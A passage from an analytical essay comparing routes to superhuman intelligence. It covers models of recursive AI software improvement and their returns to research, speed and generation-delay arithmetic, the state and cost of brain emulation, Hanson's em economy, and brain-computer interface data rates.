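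I think this shows that a program cut off from the outside world would stop improving. It shows much less about a laboratory, where the program's developers can run experiments and buy chips. We also can't infer from a limit on perfect calculation how far today's systems are from that limit, and the growth rate before the limit matters a good deal to people living at the time.

### When ideas get harder to find

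Bostrom gave no units for intelligence, effort or recalcitrance. Economists have mostly avoided this problem by modelling software efficiency, which is easier to measure. Efficiency doubles when developers can reach the same level of performance with half as much computing. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that, by one simple measure, efficiency rose about 700-fold between 2019 and 2026.

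The usual equation, adapted from the economist Charles Jones, is

*dA/dt = c·R^λ·A^(1−β)*

where *A* is software efficiency, *R* is the research effort at the time and *c* is a constant. The exponent *λ* is usually below 1, because researchers who work at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent *β* measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If *β* were zero, a team of fixed size could keep efficiency growing at a steady percentage for ever. If it is positive, the same team's percentage growth keeps slowing.

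*β* seems to be positive. Cunningham and colleagues cite research by the economist Nicholas Bloom and others, who found that industries from agriculture to semiconductors needed ever more research effort to keep growing steadily. They also cite Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, among others, who estimated that software progress would not accelerate if research effort stayed the same.

Once software does the research, doubling its efficiency, *A*, doubles the number of artificial researchers that the same computers can run, so research effort, *R*, rises in proportion to *A*. The percentage growth rate of *A* is then proportional to *A^(λ−β)*, and it rises if *λ* is greater than *β*. Much of this debate is about the ratio *λ/β*, called *r*, which is the number of times that software efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research input.

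For example, suppose *r* is 1.25 and it takes a year to double the total research done so far. Software efficiency doubles 1.25 times in that year, so the same computers now supply 2.4 times as much research labour. The next doubling of cumulative research requires twice as much work, but the larger workforce finishes it in about ten months. The one after that takes eight and a half months. If nothing interfered, an endless series of doublings, including the first, would take a little over six years. With *r* at 0.8, the workforce would grow only 1.7-fold in the first year, and the next doubling would take nearly fourteen months. So software progress accelerates by itself only if *r* is above 1. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) derives the same threshold in a model that includes improvements in capability as well as efficiency.

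Ord points out that this kind of model describes an explosion of labour, because it adds researchers of the same quality. A real project could also make each researcher more intelligent, so he regards the result as something of a lower bound.

### Estimates of *r*

Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) gives a median estimate that, after AI has fully automated AI research, software has to double about five times before the pace of progress doubles. The true number could be as low as two or higher than ten. If artificial researchers don't get in each other's way (*λ* = 1), five doublings correspond to an *r* of 1.25, two to an *r* of 2, and ten to an *r* of about 1.1.

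The data behind such numbers are poor. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, a 2025 post from the research organisation Epoch AI, reports that earlier estimates gave substantial probability to values above 1 in computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. But it calls the data weak and the models misspecified, and recommends targeted experiments. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) used parameters under which the growth rate rises tenfold after about 8.5 doublings of software efficiency. This means the growth rate doubles with every 2.6 doublings of efficiency, which is roughly twice as explosive as Forethought's median.

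When growth is steady, *r* equals the growth rate of software efficiency divided by that of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues collected estimates of the yearly gain in efficiency that run from 1.5-fold, for small-scale training, to tenfold, for everything that developers do to improve a model. If research effort triples each year, roughly in line with their figures for staff and chips, *r* could be anything from 0.4 to 2.1. Without more people or computers, software progress would die away at the bottom of this range and keep accelerating at the top.

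A value above 1 implies acceleration only once software does all the research, and in 2026 people still do part of it. Cunningham and colleagues therefore multiply the return to research by how much research effort rises with AI capability and by how much capability rises with software efficiency. The product must exceed 1 for progress to accelerate. They calculate that this requires each one-point gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general score for AI models, to make AI research at least 15% more productive. Their rough estimate of the actual increase per point since coding agents appeared is 9%. The software loop therefore wasn't strong enough to sustain an acceleration by itself in September 2026, although it was getting stronger.

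They also expect growth to come in spurts. If the low-level code that runs on the chips is already 50% efficient, AI can at most double its efficiency. Further progress then depends on parts of the system that AI may be worse at improving. An *r* measured during a spurt would be a poor guide to the years after it.

### The speed explosion

Chalmers separates the intelligence explosion from a "speed explosion", which he traces to a 1985 article by the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff. Suppose that designers need two years of work to double the speed of computers, and that the designers are human-level programs running on those computers. The first doubling takes two years. The designers then think twice as fast, so they do the next two years' work in one year and the two years' work after that in six months:

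2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years

If each generation is also 10% more intelligent than the last, both speed and intelligence pass every finite level within four years. Now suppose that enhanced people also become 10% more intelligent with every two years of work, but that their brains run at the same speed as before:

2 + 2 + 2 + 2 + …

This sum has no limit. The 49 rounds that would make a mind a hundred times more intelligent take 98 years on the human schedule and less than four years on the machine schedule, although the gain per round is the same on both.

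Nobody expects the machine series to run to the end, because its eleventh generation would have to design, manufacture and install a new kind of computer in 17 hours.

Growth can reach infinity in finite time even without the doubling. Ord describes a result by the roboticist Hans Moravec, who found that this happens if the *n*th generation thinks *n*² times as fast as the first, but not if it thinks only *n* times as fast. In the second case, the generations take 2 years, 1 year, 8 months, 6 months and so on, and their total grows without limit. Even this slower growth would be alarming, because the first thousand generations would take only about 15 years.

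Ord generalises this. Growth reaches infinity in finite time only if the lengths of the rounds add up to a finite total while the gains add up to an infinite one. If the rounds can't get shorter than some minimum, growth never becomes infinite, however large the gains are. He compares the process to a microphone picking up sound from its own loudspeaker. If the two are 30 metres apart, the volume rises about once every tenth of a second, because the sound has to cross that distance before each new increase.

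### When a fixed delay sets the pace

The length of a generation is the time it takes to design an improved mind plus the delay before that mind can do research. Better researchers may cut the design time to almost nothing, but a fixed delay remains. If each generation is 10% more able than the last and design time shrinks towards zero, the yearly growth rate tends towards *ln(1.1)/T*, where *T* is the delay in years.

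| Delay | What happens during it | Growth rate per year | Time to double | Gain over 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 years | A child grows up and studies | 0.38% | 182 years | 10% |
| 5 years | A company develops and tests an implant | 1.9% | 36 years | 61% |
| 3 months | Computers train a new model | 38% | 1.8 years | About 14,000-fold |

(These rates compound continuously, so 38% amounts to 46% over a full year.)

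Cleverer designers raise the growth rate far more where the delay is short. If the first design takes five years on either route, designers who needed no time at all would raise the growth rate by only a fifth on the human route, where the 25-year delay remains. On the machine route, they would shorten a generation from five and a quarter years to three months, making the growth rate 21 times as high.

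Each generation of children would need to be about 14,000 times as able as its parents to keep up with the three-month route, because the machines go through a hundred rounds of 10% gains in the same 25 years. Larger gains per generation raise the growth rate only slowly, since it depends on the logarithm of the gain. If every generation of children were twice as able as the last, ability would grow by 2.8% a year, and if it were ten times as able, by 9.2%. The machine route could match children who gain 10% per generation if each new model were less than 0.1% more able than the last.

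The example assumes that gains never get smaller. If they halve with each generation, both routes approach the same total gain of about 21%. Five generations nearly reach it, which takes 15 months with models and 125 years with children.

It also assumes that "10% more able" has a definite meaning. Ord warns that the same progress can look exponential on one scale and linear on another. In chess, for example, the standard ratings of programs have risen roughly in a straight line, while their odds of beating a fixed opponent have risen exponentially. The growth rates in the table therefore depend on the choice of scale, but on any scale 25 years would allow a hundred rounds of improvement on the AI route and one on the enhanced-human route.

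The assumption I find least fair to people is that a generation gains only 10% however long it takes. Researchers would go on making discoveries while the children grew up, and the next babies could have the benefit of all of them at once. Parents also have children every year, so nobody would have to wait for one generation to finish before starting another. A continuous model with a delay, which Ord mentions as an alternative, allows for this:

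*dA/dt = k·A(t − T)*

Here *A* is the ability that the latest designs would give, and minds designed *T* years ago do the research. The constant *k* is how fast that research improves the designs. If *k* is 10% a year, ability eventually grows by 3.8% a year with a 25-year delay, 7.0% with five years and 9.8% with three months. Growth is still faster with machines, but by a factor of about two and a half, compared with a hundred in the earlier example.

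The gap widens again as research speeds up. If research becomes a hundred times faster, growth with the 25-year delay rises to only 16% a year, while growth with the three-month delay rises to 383%. So a long delay has a limited effect on growth while discoveries are slow, and reduces it most when minds get good at improving minds, as people who predict runaway growth expect. Even this version is too favorable to the human route, because it assumes the newest adults do all the research as soon as they are trained, without their less able elders.

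The 25-year figure could be too low. Another commenter on Grace's post thought that a person needs about 16 years to develop their full reasoning ability and another 20 to become a chief hardware architect. If a generation took 36 years in the original example, growth would fall to 0.26% a year. An exceptionally able child might need less time to study, but would still take years to grow up.

### Delays that can shrink

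Forethought puts the training time for a leading model in 2025 at roughly three months, though one to two years passed between major models. The main difference from childhood is that developers can shorten training. If they make training twice as efficient, they can train a more capable model in the same time or an equally capable one in half the time, whereas parents can't trade a child's improved genes for a shorter childhood.

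Forethought used this trade-off to estimate how much retraining would slow an explosion. If software must double five times to double the pace of research, a sixth doubling is needed to halve the training time as well, so acceleration takes about 20% longer. If one doubling would otherwise have been enough, retraining raises the number to two, a proportionally much larger delay. The estimate assumes that developers can spread the training over many chips at once.

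Retraining would matter more if AI took over the research suddenly. Forethought also modelled a case in which this happens while training still takes 100 days and software is already improving about ten times as fast as in 2025. In one version, modelled capabilities became infinite after five months if every improvement took effect at once, and after 16 months if the model needed continual retraining. Starting with a training time of 30 days shortened the 16 months to ten. A real process would reach some limit before capabilities became infinite. In these models, training delays lengthen an explosion from months to a year or more, whereas waiting for enhanced children to grow up would lengthen it to generations.

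Some improvements don't have to wait for a new generation. Developers can give a finished model better instructions or tools, or make it cheaper to run, just as adults can learn to use a new tool. Ord doubts that such quick improvements would achieve very much alone. A program that keeps rewriting the software around a fixed model can finish each round in seconds, but it would probably soon reach the limit of what that model can do. Each round of improving training methods takes months, and developing a successor to the most advanced chip-making machines could take decades.

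For this reason Ord expects machines to have a minimum generation time too, though a much shorter one than people have. He considers it plausible that AI will take over more and more of the research, so that generations get shorter and growth accelerates. On this path, when generations can't get any shorter, growth settles into a fast but steady exponential, and it later levels off as the systems approach some ceiling. He suggests requiring leading laboratories to report their generation times, because a change in them could give warning of an explosion. Even a constant tenfold speed-up would bring a decade's worth of progress every year.

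## Brains, computers and emulated brains

Much of the difference in generation time between people and machines comes from what their minds run on. The table compares brains and computers, using speed figures from Bostrom's *Superintelligence*.

| | Human brain | Computer |
|---|---|---|
| Signalling rate | At most about 200 signals a second per neuron | About 2 billion ticks a second (2 GHz) |
| Signal speed | Up to 120 metres a second | Up to the speed of light, 300 million metres a second |
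| Size | About 1.2 litres, inside a skull | As large as a building, or larger |
| Copying | Nobody can copy a brain | Minutes |
| Editing | Drugs, surgery or genetic change, often hard to undo | Developers can change a copy and keep the original |
| Sharing memories | Speech, writing and pictures | Programs can copy data directly |
| Energy use | About 20 watts | Up to 700 watts for one Nvidia H100, a common AI chip |

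### Comparisons that mislead

*Superintelligence 5*, a 2014 post from the reading group on Bostrom's book, puts the computer's advantage over the brain at ten million to one for the speed of components and about two million to one for communication between them. A mind in a computer would not necessarily think millions of times as fast as a person, because a processor core does very little in one clock cycle, perhaps adding two numbers, while a neuron combines signals from thousands of other neurons before it fires.

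One way to measure that work is to count the operations a computer needs to imitate a neuron. Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer* (2026), estimates that a fairly simple model neuron needs one to ten million operations a second. A core that does two billion operations a second, one per tick, can simulate between 200 and 2,000 of these neurons in real time. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 post of rough estimates, uses a more detailed model that also tracks every synapse, the junction where one neuron passes signals to another. That model needs about 160 million operations a second per neuron, so the same core can simulate only 12 of the human brain's 86 billion neurons, which all work at once.

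The ten-million-to-one ratio does matter for problems that need many steps in sequence. In half a second, neurons that fire 200 times a second can complete about 100 steps one after another, while a processor completes a billion. The brain compensates by doing an enormous number of things in parallel, but that doesn't help with a long calculation that can't be split up.

The ratio of signal speeds leaves out distance. A brain is about 17 centimetres long, so its fastest signals cross it in 1.4 milliseconds. A computer that could imitate a whole human brain would fill a data centre. If the building is 100 metres across, light crosses it in a third of a microsecond. The computer's advantage is then about 4,000 to one, and delays in switches and cables would reduce it further.

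Engineers can also keep adding components to a computer, whereas a brain has to fit in a skull. *Taking superintelligence seriously* (Brundage, 2015), a review of Bostrom's book, quotes the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio's doubt about how far this helps. Bengio suggested that growing complexity might limit intelligence, which could explain why whales and elephants aren't superintelligent despite their bigger brains. Elephants have an estimated 257 billion neurons, three times as many as people. Bengio's point is fair about size alone, but AI developers have since made their models far more capable, in large part by making them bigger and training them on more data.

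The brain uses far less energy than a computer emulating it would. The 2026 post estimates that one emulation running at human speed would need about 20,000 H100s, which at full power would draw 14 megawatts, as much as 700,000 brains. An AI that doesn't imitate neurons needs much less computing power. Joseph Carlsmith's central estimate, cited in the post, is that 10¹⁵ operations a second would be enough to match the brain's cognitive work. That is about 14,000 times fewer than the detailed model requires before any shortcuts. The computing power needed therefore depends largely on whether the goal is to match the brain's abilities or to simulate how it works.

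### Copying, editing and sharing

In *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, Kaj Sotala (2012) surveyed what a digital mind could do that a person can't. Sotala's list included faster hardware, self-improvement through means such as better algorithms, new mental modules and changed motives, and advantages in cooperation such as copying, better communication and the transfer of skills. A digital mind might also avoid some human handicaps, including biases.

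Bostrom's list overlaps with this one, but he adds that digital minds could be more reliable and live longer, that copies could share the same goals, and that designers could give a mind dedicated software for fields such as programming, where people have to rely on slow general reasoning. People see without effort because a large part of the brain specialises in vision, but they have no comparable specialisation for programming.

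Copying probably matters most for growth, because a digital mind has to be trained only once. Editing makes each attempt at improvement less risky, because developers can discard a change that fails. And when one program learns something, others can get that knowledge without studying.

### An emulation is human and digital

An enhanced person is human and biological, and an AI is artificial and digital, so comparing them can't show which of these differences sets the growth rate. A brain emulation is both human and digital. It would start with a particular person's knowledge, habits and motives, but others could copy, pause, speed up and edit it.

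Suppose someone emulates a trained researcher, makes 10,000 copies and runs each at ten times normal speed. Together the copies would do 100,000 years of work every year, but they would duplicate some of each other's efforts, and many experiments would take as long as before. For illustration, the table sets *λ*, the exponent that measures duplication in the model of software progress, at 0.5. At that value, 10,000 researchers are only 100 times as productive as one.

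| Case | Rate of progress, compared with the original person |
|---|---|
| One emulation at ten times normal speed | 10 |
| 10,000 copies at normal speed, no duplication | 10,000 |
| 10,000 copies at ten times normal speed, no duplication | 100,000 |
| The same, with *λ* = 0.5 | 1,000 |
| The same, if half the work was waiting for experiments | About 180 |

In the last row, only half of the work is thinking, and faster thinking shortens only that half, so each copy works 1.8 times as fast as the person did. In mathematics, where there is little to wait for, the copies would work nearly ten times as fast. Pausing a copy while it waits doesn't bring the results any sooner, but it frees the processors for another copy, since a paused copy needs only storage.

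Making a mind faster isn't equivalent to adding more minds. *Superintelligence 5* points out that a person who thought and acted ten times as fast would find a fact on the internet ten times as quickly, whereas ten people searching together would be only slightly faster than one. A commenter on the post argued that adding scientists now achieves almost nothing. By their count, the number of significant advances stayed about the same from 1800 to 2000, while the number of scientists grew at least a thousandfold.

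A researcher who had worked on graphene, a form of carbon one atom thick, replied that the problems had become harder. The early experiments were fairly simple, but a few years later a publishable result required building a flawless, intricate stack of several materials. The researcher also doubted that science would keep its present pace with as few people as it had in the 1700s. Harder problems seem the better explanation, but the historical record fits both. The difference matters for the 10,000 copies, which would help far more if problems have become harder than if the scientific community can't absorb any more work.

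All the multiplication in the table comes from being digital. An emulation's human origin gives it a researcher's skill at the start, which AI developers have to produce by training. After that, its human origin is mostly a disadvantage. The brain didn't evolve to be easy to edit, and an exact copy is as hard to understand as the original. As the copies learned, their wiring would change in different ways, so they probably couldn't merge their memories and would have to explain their discoveries in words. Replacing them all with new copies of whichever one had learned the most would discard what the others knew, and the others might reasonably object.

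The example also describes a single jump. Growth continues only if the team keeps producing more chips, faster chips or better minds. Emulation would speed up the search for better minds. A change to the brain that takes six months to assess in a person would take 18 days at ten times normal speed, and the original would survive a mistake, though the copy that suffered it might have as strong a claim to protection. For changes that act during development, an emulated child could be ready for research in two and a half years instead of 25, if a growing brain could be emulated. If each generation brought a 10% gain and designing it took no time, that would raise the growth rate from 0.38% to 3.8% a year.

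The world doesn't have enough hardware today to run the 10,000 copies in this example. The 2026 post forecasts that the world will have AI chips equivalent to 40 million H100s by the end of 2026, enough for 2,000 emulations if the chips were used for nothing else. Running all 10,000 copies would take the equivalent of 200 million H100s and cost about $400 million an hour.

Emulated people would not reach ten times human speed either. The model advances in steps of 100 microseconds, and all the chips have to exchange results before the next step begins. At ten times human speed, each step would have to finish in 10 microseconds, but the calculation alone takes about 11. According to the post, the practical limit is about five times human speed, even though the computer's components are ten million times faster than the brain's.

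At those speeds, an hour of an emulation's work would cost between $8,000 and $40,000, compared with about $200 for a senior professional. Computing per dollar would have to double five to eight times to close the gap. The 20,000 chips needed to run one emulation could instead run 1,250 to 2,500 copies of a leading AI model.

### Giving up the biological core

Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, describes two main ways to give up the biological core, which he expected would otherwise keep enhanced people from matching digital systems:

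- **Gradual replacement.** Tiny devices each attach to one neuron, learn to imitate it and take its place, until no living neurons remain.
- **Scanning.** Technicians freeze the brain, record its neurons and connections layer by layer, and load the result into a computer. This destroys the original. A scan that left the brain intact would need imaging technology that Chalmers thought was not yet on the horizon.

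Gradually replacing a brain's neurons with artificial ones would bring little extra speed until the replacement was almost complete. Each artificial neuron would have to respond as the old one did, in time with its living neighbours, so a brain that was 99% artificial would still be limited by the speed of the remaining 1%. Growth would speed up sharply only when the whole mind was digital and could run as fast as the hardware allowed.

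Philosophers disagree about whether the person would survive. Some hold that only living things can be conscious, in which case the emulation would not be. Chalmers thinks it more likely that consciousness depends on how a system is organised, whatever it is made of. He argues that if consciousness disappeared as neurons were gradually replaced, it would have to vanish when a single neuron was replaced or fade while the person went on insisting that nothing had changed. He finds both implausible.

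Even a conscious upload might be a different person from the one scanned. If a scan left Dave's brain intact, we would naturally call the living man Dave and the digital one a copy. It is hard to see why destroying the brain should turn the copy into Dave. One reply is that a person survives as whatever continues them most closely, which would be the digital Dave once the brain is gone. Chalmers leans towards thinking that people would survive destructive scanning, but says he would hesitate before trying it.

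An emulated population could grow whichever side is right. It would need only a few talented people who were willing to take the risk.

### Hanson's economy of emulations

Robin Hanson's *The Age of Em* (2016) gives the fullest account of such a population. Hanson assumed that emulations, or "ems", would arrive before AI as broadly capable as humans, and that engineers would know how to run them but not how to improve them much. Employers would copy the most productive people many times, so most ems would be copies of a few hundred people. Competition between copies would push wages down towards the cost of the hardware they run on. A typical em would run about 1,000 times as fast as a person.

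Hanson expected this economy to double about every month, partly by extrapolating from past changes in the pace of growth. Doubling every month would multiply output about 4,000-fold in a year. The world economy now takes roughly twenty years to double. A firm that keeps adding machines today eventually runs short of people to use them, and the supply of people grows slowly. If factories could produce workers as well as machines, labour and capital would grow together, as fast as the factories could reproduce themselves.

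This growth comes from the number and speed of minds, and doesn't require any mind better than the best human one. It would even seem slow to the ems. At 1,000 times human speed, an em experiences 83 years in a month, so a typical em would see the economy double about once in a lifetime. Software that didn't originate from human brains would have the same effect if it could do the same jobs.

The speed Hanson assumes looks doubtful on anything like current hardware. By the 2026 estimates, beyond about 100 times human speed each step of the model would last only a microsecond, about as long as a message takes to cross a data centre's network and return. Adding chips wouldn't help, so ems that fast would need much more compact computers. AI systems also already do a good deal of paid work, while nobody has finished emulating a worm, so events haven't followed the order in Hanson's scenario.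 His figures are probably more useful now as a forecast of what cheap AI labour could do.

### Where emulation stands

In *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) distinguish an emulation from a simulation. A simulation only has to produce the same outputs as the brain, while an emulation has to produce them through the same internal causes. For example, a language model trained on somebody's diary might imitate the writer's style, but if asked about a childhood memory that isn't in the diary, it would probably make something up. An emulation would either have the memory or report that it had none.

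The first step is to make a connectome, a map of all the connections between neurons. Researchers cut a dead brain into very thin slices, photograph them under a microscope, trace the neurons by computer and then correct the tracing errors.

| Animal | Neurons | Connectome | What models reproduce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | 300 | About ten, the first in 1986 | Basic crawling and sensing |
| Fruit fly | About 140,000 | Complete for a female brain and a male nervous system | Circuits for feeding and grooming |
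| Mouse | 70 million | One cubic millimetre, 0.2% of the brain | Activity in parts of the visual cortex |
| Human | 86 billion | One cubic millimetre, 0.00007% of the brain | Coarse signals from brain scans |

The mouse and human samples are far from finished. Researchers had checked only 104 of about 16,000 cells in the human sample. The fly is the most advanced case. Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* presents the complete map of a male fly's brain, and BriefTea's *Google maps fruit fly brain after ten-year project* (2026) reports 166,000 neurons and 125 million connections.

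In 2024 Philip Shiu and colleagues used the female map to build a model of more than 127,000 neurons. They took the wiring from the map and fitted only one number, the overall strength of the connections. When they activated the model's sugar-sensing neurons, signals spread to the neurons that extend the fly's mouthparts. They checked 164 predictions against experiments, and 91% were right. That is impressive for a model with one adjustable number, but its neurons don't fire until someone stimulates them, and feeding is only part of what a real fly does, along with flying, courting and learning.

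In March 2026 the startup Eon Systems released a video of a virtual fly that walks, feeds and grooms itself. According to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly in a simulated body*, the company had connected a model of over 125,000 neurons to a simulated body. Carboncopies, which promotes brain emulation, reports that the chief executive then seemed to confirm that Eon had uploaded a fly. The post *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* rejected the claim, and Carboncopies called for agreed definitions and tests of success. Eon's own technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), described the fly as a work in progress and a first step.

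A map of a brain's wiring isn't enough to emulate it. Researchers have had the roundworm's wiring map for forty years and still can't emulate the worm. The map shows which neurons touch, but signals often take other paths, because neurons also release chemicals that act at a distance. Recordings of living worms could supply the missing information, but the best ones cover about half the neurons, for minutes at a time.

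A human-scale simulation already exists, in a very limited sense. Researchers at Fudan University in China ran 86 billion simple model neurons on about 14,000 graphics chips. They estimated the wiring from brain scans far too coarse to show individual neurons, and the simulation ran 65 to 119 times slower than real time, mainly because the chips spent so long waiting for messages from each other. The simulated activity correlated fairly well with scans of a real brain. By Zanichelli and colleagues' definition, this is closer to a simulation than an emulation. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) describes a project that plans to train a model of the human brain on data that scientists will collect over five years. That model may also be closer to a simulation.

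Most of these models also leave out learning. According to the 2026 post, neuroscientists understand fairly well how a neuron responds within milliseconds, but understand much less well how its connections change over hours and days. An emulation with fixed connections might behave plausibly for a few minutes but be unable to form new memories, which would make it useless as a researcher. An emulation with slightly wrong learning rules might resemble a person who has taken a drug for years.

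### Costs and dates

Mapping brains has become much cheaper. The first worm connectome cost about $16,500 per neuron, while recent projects on small animals cost about $100 per neuron. In 2023 a report for the Wellcome Trust estimated that mapping a mouse brain would cost $200–300 million for imaging, plus $7–21 billion for people to correct the tracing, and could take 17 years. Schons now thinks it could be done in about five years for $100 million, because researchers can expand tissue until ordinary microscopes show its connections, label neurons with protein "barcodes", and use AI to correct most errors.

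For working emulations, Schons gives these estimates:

| Brain | Cost | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Fly or young fish | About $100 million | Three to eight years from 2026 |
| Mouse | About $1 billion | 2030s |
| Human | Tens of billions of dollars | Late 2040s |

Schons warns that the mouse and human projects could easily cost ten times as much, and that the human one could take 20 to 50 years longer. The cost estimate for the human project looks optimistic even against another figure in the essay, a simple extrapolation from the mouse that would put the first human connectome alone at about $100 billion.

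These first emulations would be generic, because researchers would have to combine data from many brains. A generic emulation wouldn't contain any particular researcher's training, so someone would have to educate it before making the 10,000 copies in the example. At five times human speed, 25 years of upbringing and study would take five years. This education would have to happen only once, but it would require the rules for learning, which researchers don't yet have.

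### Brain-inspired AI first

Bostrom (2014), in *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen*, argued that a cruder form of brain emulation would probably produce a distorted, "human-ish" mind before anyone could copy a person faithfully. Even before that, he thought, the work would probably spill over into neuromorphic AI, which borrows principles from the brain without reproducing it in detail. If so, funding for brain emulation would also speed up artificial intelligence to some extent.

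Hobbyists have already done this on a small scale. BriefTea reports that people are training simulated brains based on the male fly's wiring map to play video games such as *Doom*. A network trained this way has a fly's wiring, but it is an AI system.

The spillover now seems to speed up AI progress only slightly, though. Developers built today's systems without a map of any mammal's brain, and the 2026 post estimates that spending $100 million on emulation would bring advanced AI forward by about a day. AI now helps emulation research much more than emulation research helps AI. For example, Google's AI tool PATHFINDER cuts the human work of correcting neuron tracings about 80-fold.

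More capable AI could presumably do most of the analysis and experimental design, but the tissue would still need weeks of chemical treatment, and neurons grown for experiments take one to three months to mature. According to the post, a human emulation would therefore probably take at least six months after AI can do all the intellectual work, and more realistically over a year.

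## Brain-computer interfaces as a route to superhuman intelligence

A brain-computer interface leaves the mind in its living brain, whereas emulation would take it out. Surgeons already implant these interfaces in patients, so the technology is far ahead of emulation. How far it can raise intelligence depends on how much information the connection carries and how much of it the brain can use.

### Reading and writing signals

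When a neuron fires, it produces a voltage spike about a thousandth of a second long, which an electrode within roughly a tenth of a millimetre can detect. The implant counts the spikes at each electrode, and a program called a decoder turns the counts into a command. To train the decoder, researchers ask the patient to attempt particular movements. One neuron might fire 40 times a second when the patient tries to move a hand to the right and 10 times when they try to move it left. A single neuron's firing rate is unreliable, but a decoder that combines the rates of a few hundred neurons can estimate the intended direction and speed, and move a cursor to match.

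Speech implants record activity in the part of the brain that controls the lips, tongue and voice box. Most speech decoders first identify the sounds the patient is trying to make, and a language model then picks the most likely words.

Researchers can train these decoders because they know what the patient was trying to do. The neurons for each part of the body are also fairly close together, and a patient who sees the cursor drift can steer it back. Decoding the thoughts of someone trying to prove a theorem would be much harder, because the relevant activity extends over much of the brain and not even the thinker could say from moment to moment what the correct reading would be.

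An electrode writes a signal by passing a small current that makes nearby neurons fire. This can make a person see a spot of light or feel a touch. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (Jiang, 2026) cites an experiment in which artificial touch improved control of a robotic arm. Knowledge is much harder to write, because it depends on the strengths of connections among huge numbers of neurons, and nobody knows which connections to change.

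### The best rates so far

Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, thought 100 bits a second would help stroke patients and gave a figure of about a million bits a second for a connection to the optic nerve. A bit is the information in a choice between two equally likely options, so picking one square from a grid of 900 conveys nearly ten bits.

Neuralink, which Elon Musk founded in 2016, makes the best-known implant. Its first patient was Noland Arbaugh, who had been paralysed from the neck down in an accident. Vance's *The Merge* describes how, in January 2024, a surgeon removed a circular piece of Arbaugh's skull and a robot sewed threads of electrodes into his motor cortex, the area that controls movement. Arbaugh can now move a cursor by thinking about where it should go.

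Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026) reports that Neuralink had 21 participants by January 2026 and that an able-bodied person using a mouse reaches 8 to 10 bits a second. In October Neuralink announced a cursor record slightly above that range, according to Antipov's *Рекорд мозга. Neuralink заявила* (2026). The company had trained its decoder on 50,000 hours of brain signals. Calibration also became several times faster, according to Jin's *Курсор научился «телепортироваться», скорость выше, чем у здоровых людей* (2026). Because the decoder is software, patients can benefit from a better one without another operation. Results from one participant in Neuralink's speech trial have been published so far, and 凤凰网's *马斯克旗下脑机公司Neuralink新突破* (2026) gives the details.

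Neuralink has several rivals. At the University of California, Davis, researchers gave a speech implant to a patient with ALS, a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling movement. *UC Davis brain implant lets ALS patient speak with 99% accuracy* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the patient has used the implant every day for two years without researchers present, and works full time. Paradromics, a Texas company, benchmarked its device before its human study began (Paradromics, 2026). In September 2026 the company announced that its first participant had used the implant to answer open-ended questions and talk to her grandchildren on the phone. *Inside the race to put computers in the human brain* (Forlini, 2026) covers the competition between Neuralink and Synchron. Synchron threads its electrodes into a vein beside the motor cortex, so surgeons don't have to open the skull, but the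 signal is weaker because the electrodes are farther from the neurons.

| Device | Design | People behind the result | Result | Bits a second | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuralink, cursor | Threads in the motor cortex | One | Controls a cursor | 11.3 | Antipov |
| Neuralink, speech | Threads in the cortex | One, of about six planned | 75 words a minute, 5.8% of them wrong | About 6 | 凤凰网 |
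| UC Davis, speech | Grids of tiny needles in the speech area | One | 99% accuracy over two years | – | Constantin |
| Paradromics, benchmark | Fine electrodes in the cortex | None; animals only | Identifies sounds the animal hears | Over 200 | Paradromics |
| Synchron | Mesh of electrodes in a vein | A few patients | Simple selections | 1 to 2, by a rival's comparison | Paradromics |

The bit rate for Neuralink's speech trial uses a method from *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024), which counts five characters per word and one bit per character. Each character adds little information because English is so predictable.

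The best rate in a person is therefore about a ninth of Vinge's lower figure. But Vinge seems to have overestimated how much patients need. The UC Davis patient can hold a job with a device that produces ordinary speech, which carries far fewer than 100 bits a second when measured this way. The UC Davis result is also the best evidence of reliability. Neuralink's speech figures come from one person's first week, and the company hasn't said what the test consisted of or whether the performance lasted.

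Paradromics measured its rate of 200 bits a second by playing sounds to animals and working out from their brain activity which sounds they were hearing. The company says this is 10 to 20 times the rates in trials by Neuralink and BrainGate, an academic group, but it is a different kind of measurement. It tests how much the electrodes can pick up, but not how quickly a patient using the device can decide what to say.

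Speech decoders have recently gained more in accuracy than in speed. Zheng and Meister cite a 2023 implant that reached 62 words a minute and got about 24% of words wrong, with a vocabulary the same size as Neuralink's current one. Neuralink's participant was only a fifth faster but made a quarter as many errors. Both speeds are well short of healthy speech, which Zheng and Meister put at 160 words a minute for clear narration, so implants still have room to get faster.

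No implant has come near Vinge's million bits a second. Even that rate would be below that of a healthy optic nerve, which Zheng and Meister estimate carries up to about 100 million. They also wrote that after decades of work, everyone with an electrode array in the eye was still legally blind. But in 2025 Frank Holz and colleagues reported that a 378-pixel chip under the retina had meaningfully improved the sight of 26 of the 32 patients who completed a year with it, restoring part of the central vision they had lost.

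### Memory and reasoning

No implant has been shown to make a healthy person better at reasoning. Gordon and Seth (2024), in *Ethical considerations for the use of brain–computer interfaces for cognitive enhancement*, discuss such enhancement as a future possibility. The closest results come from a few memory experiments, all with epilepsy patients who already had electrodes in their brains so that doctors could locate their seizures.

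Robert Hampson and colleagues (2018) recorded from the hippocampus, which helps form memories, while patients looked at pictures and later had to pick them out. They used each patient's recordings to model the firing patterns that went with successful memories. When they stimulated the hippocampus with those patterns, short-term memory for the pictures improved by 37%, and the patients did about 35% better on a later test.

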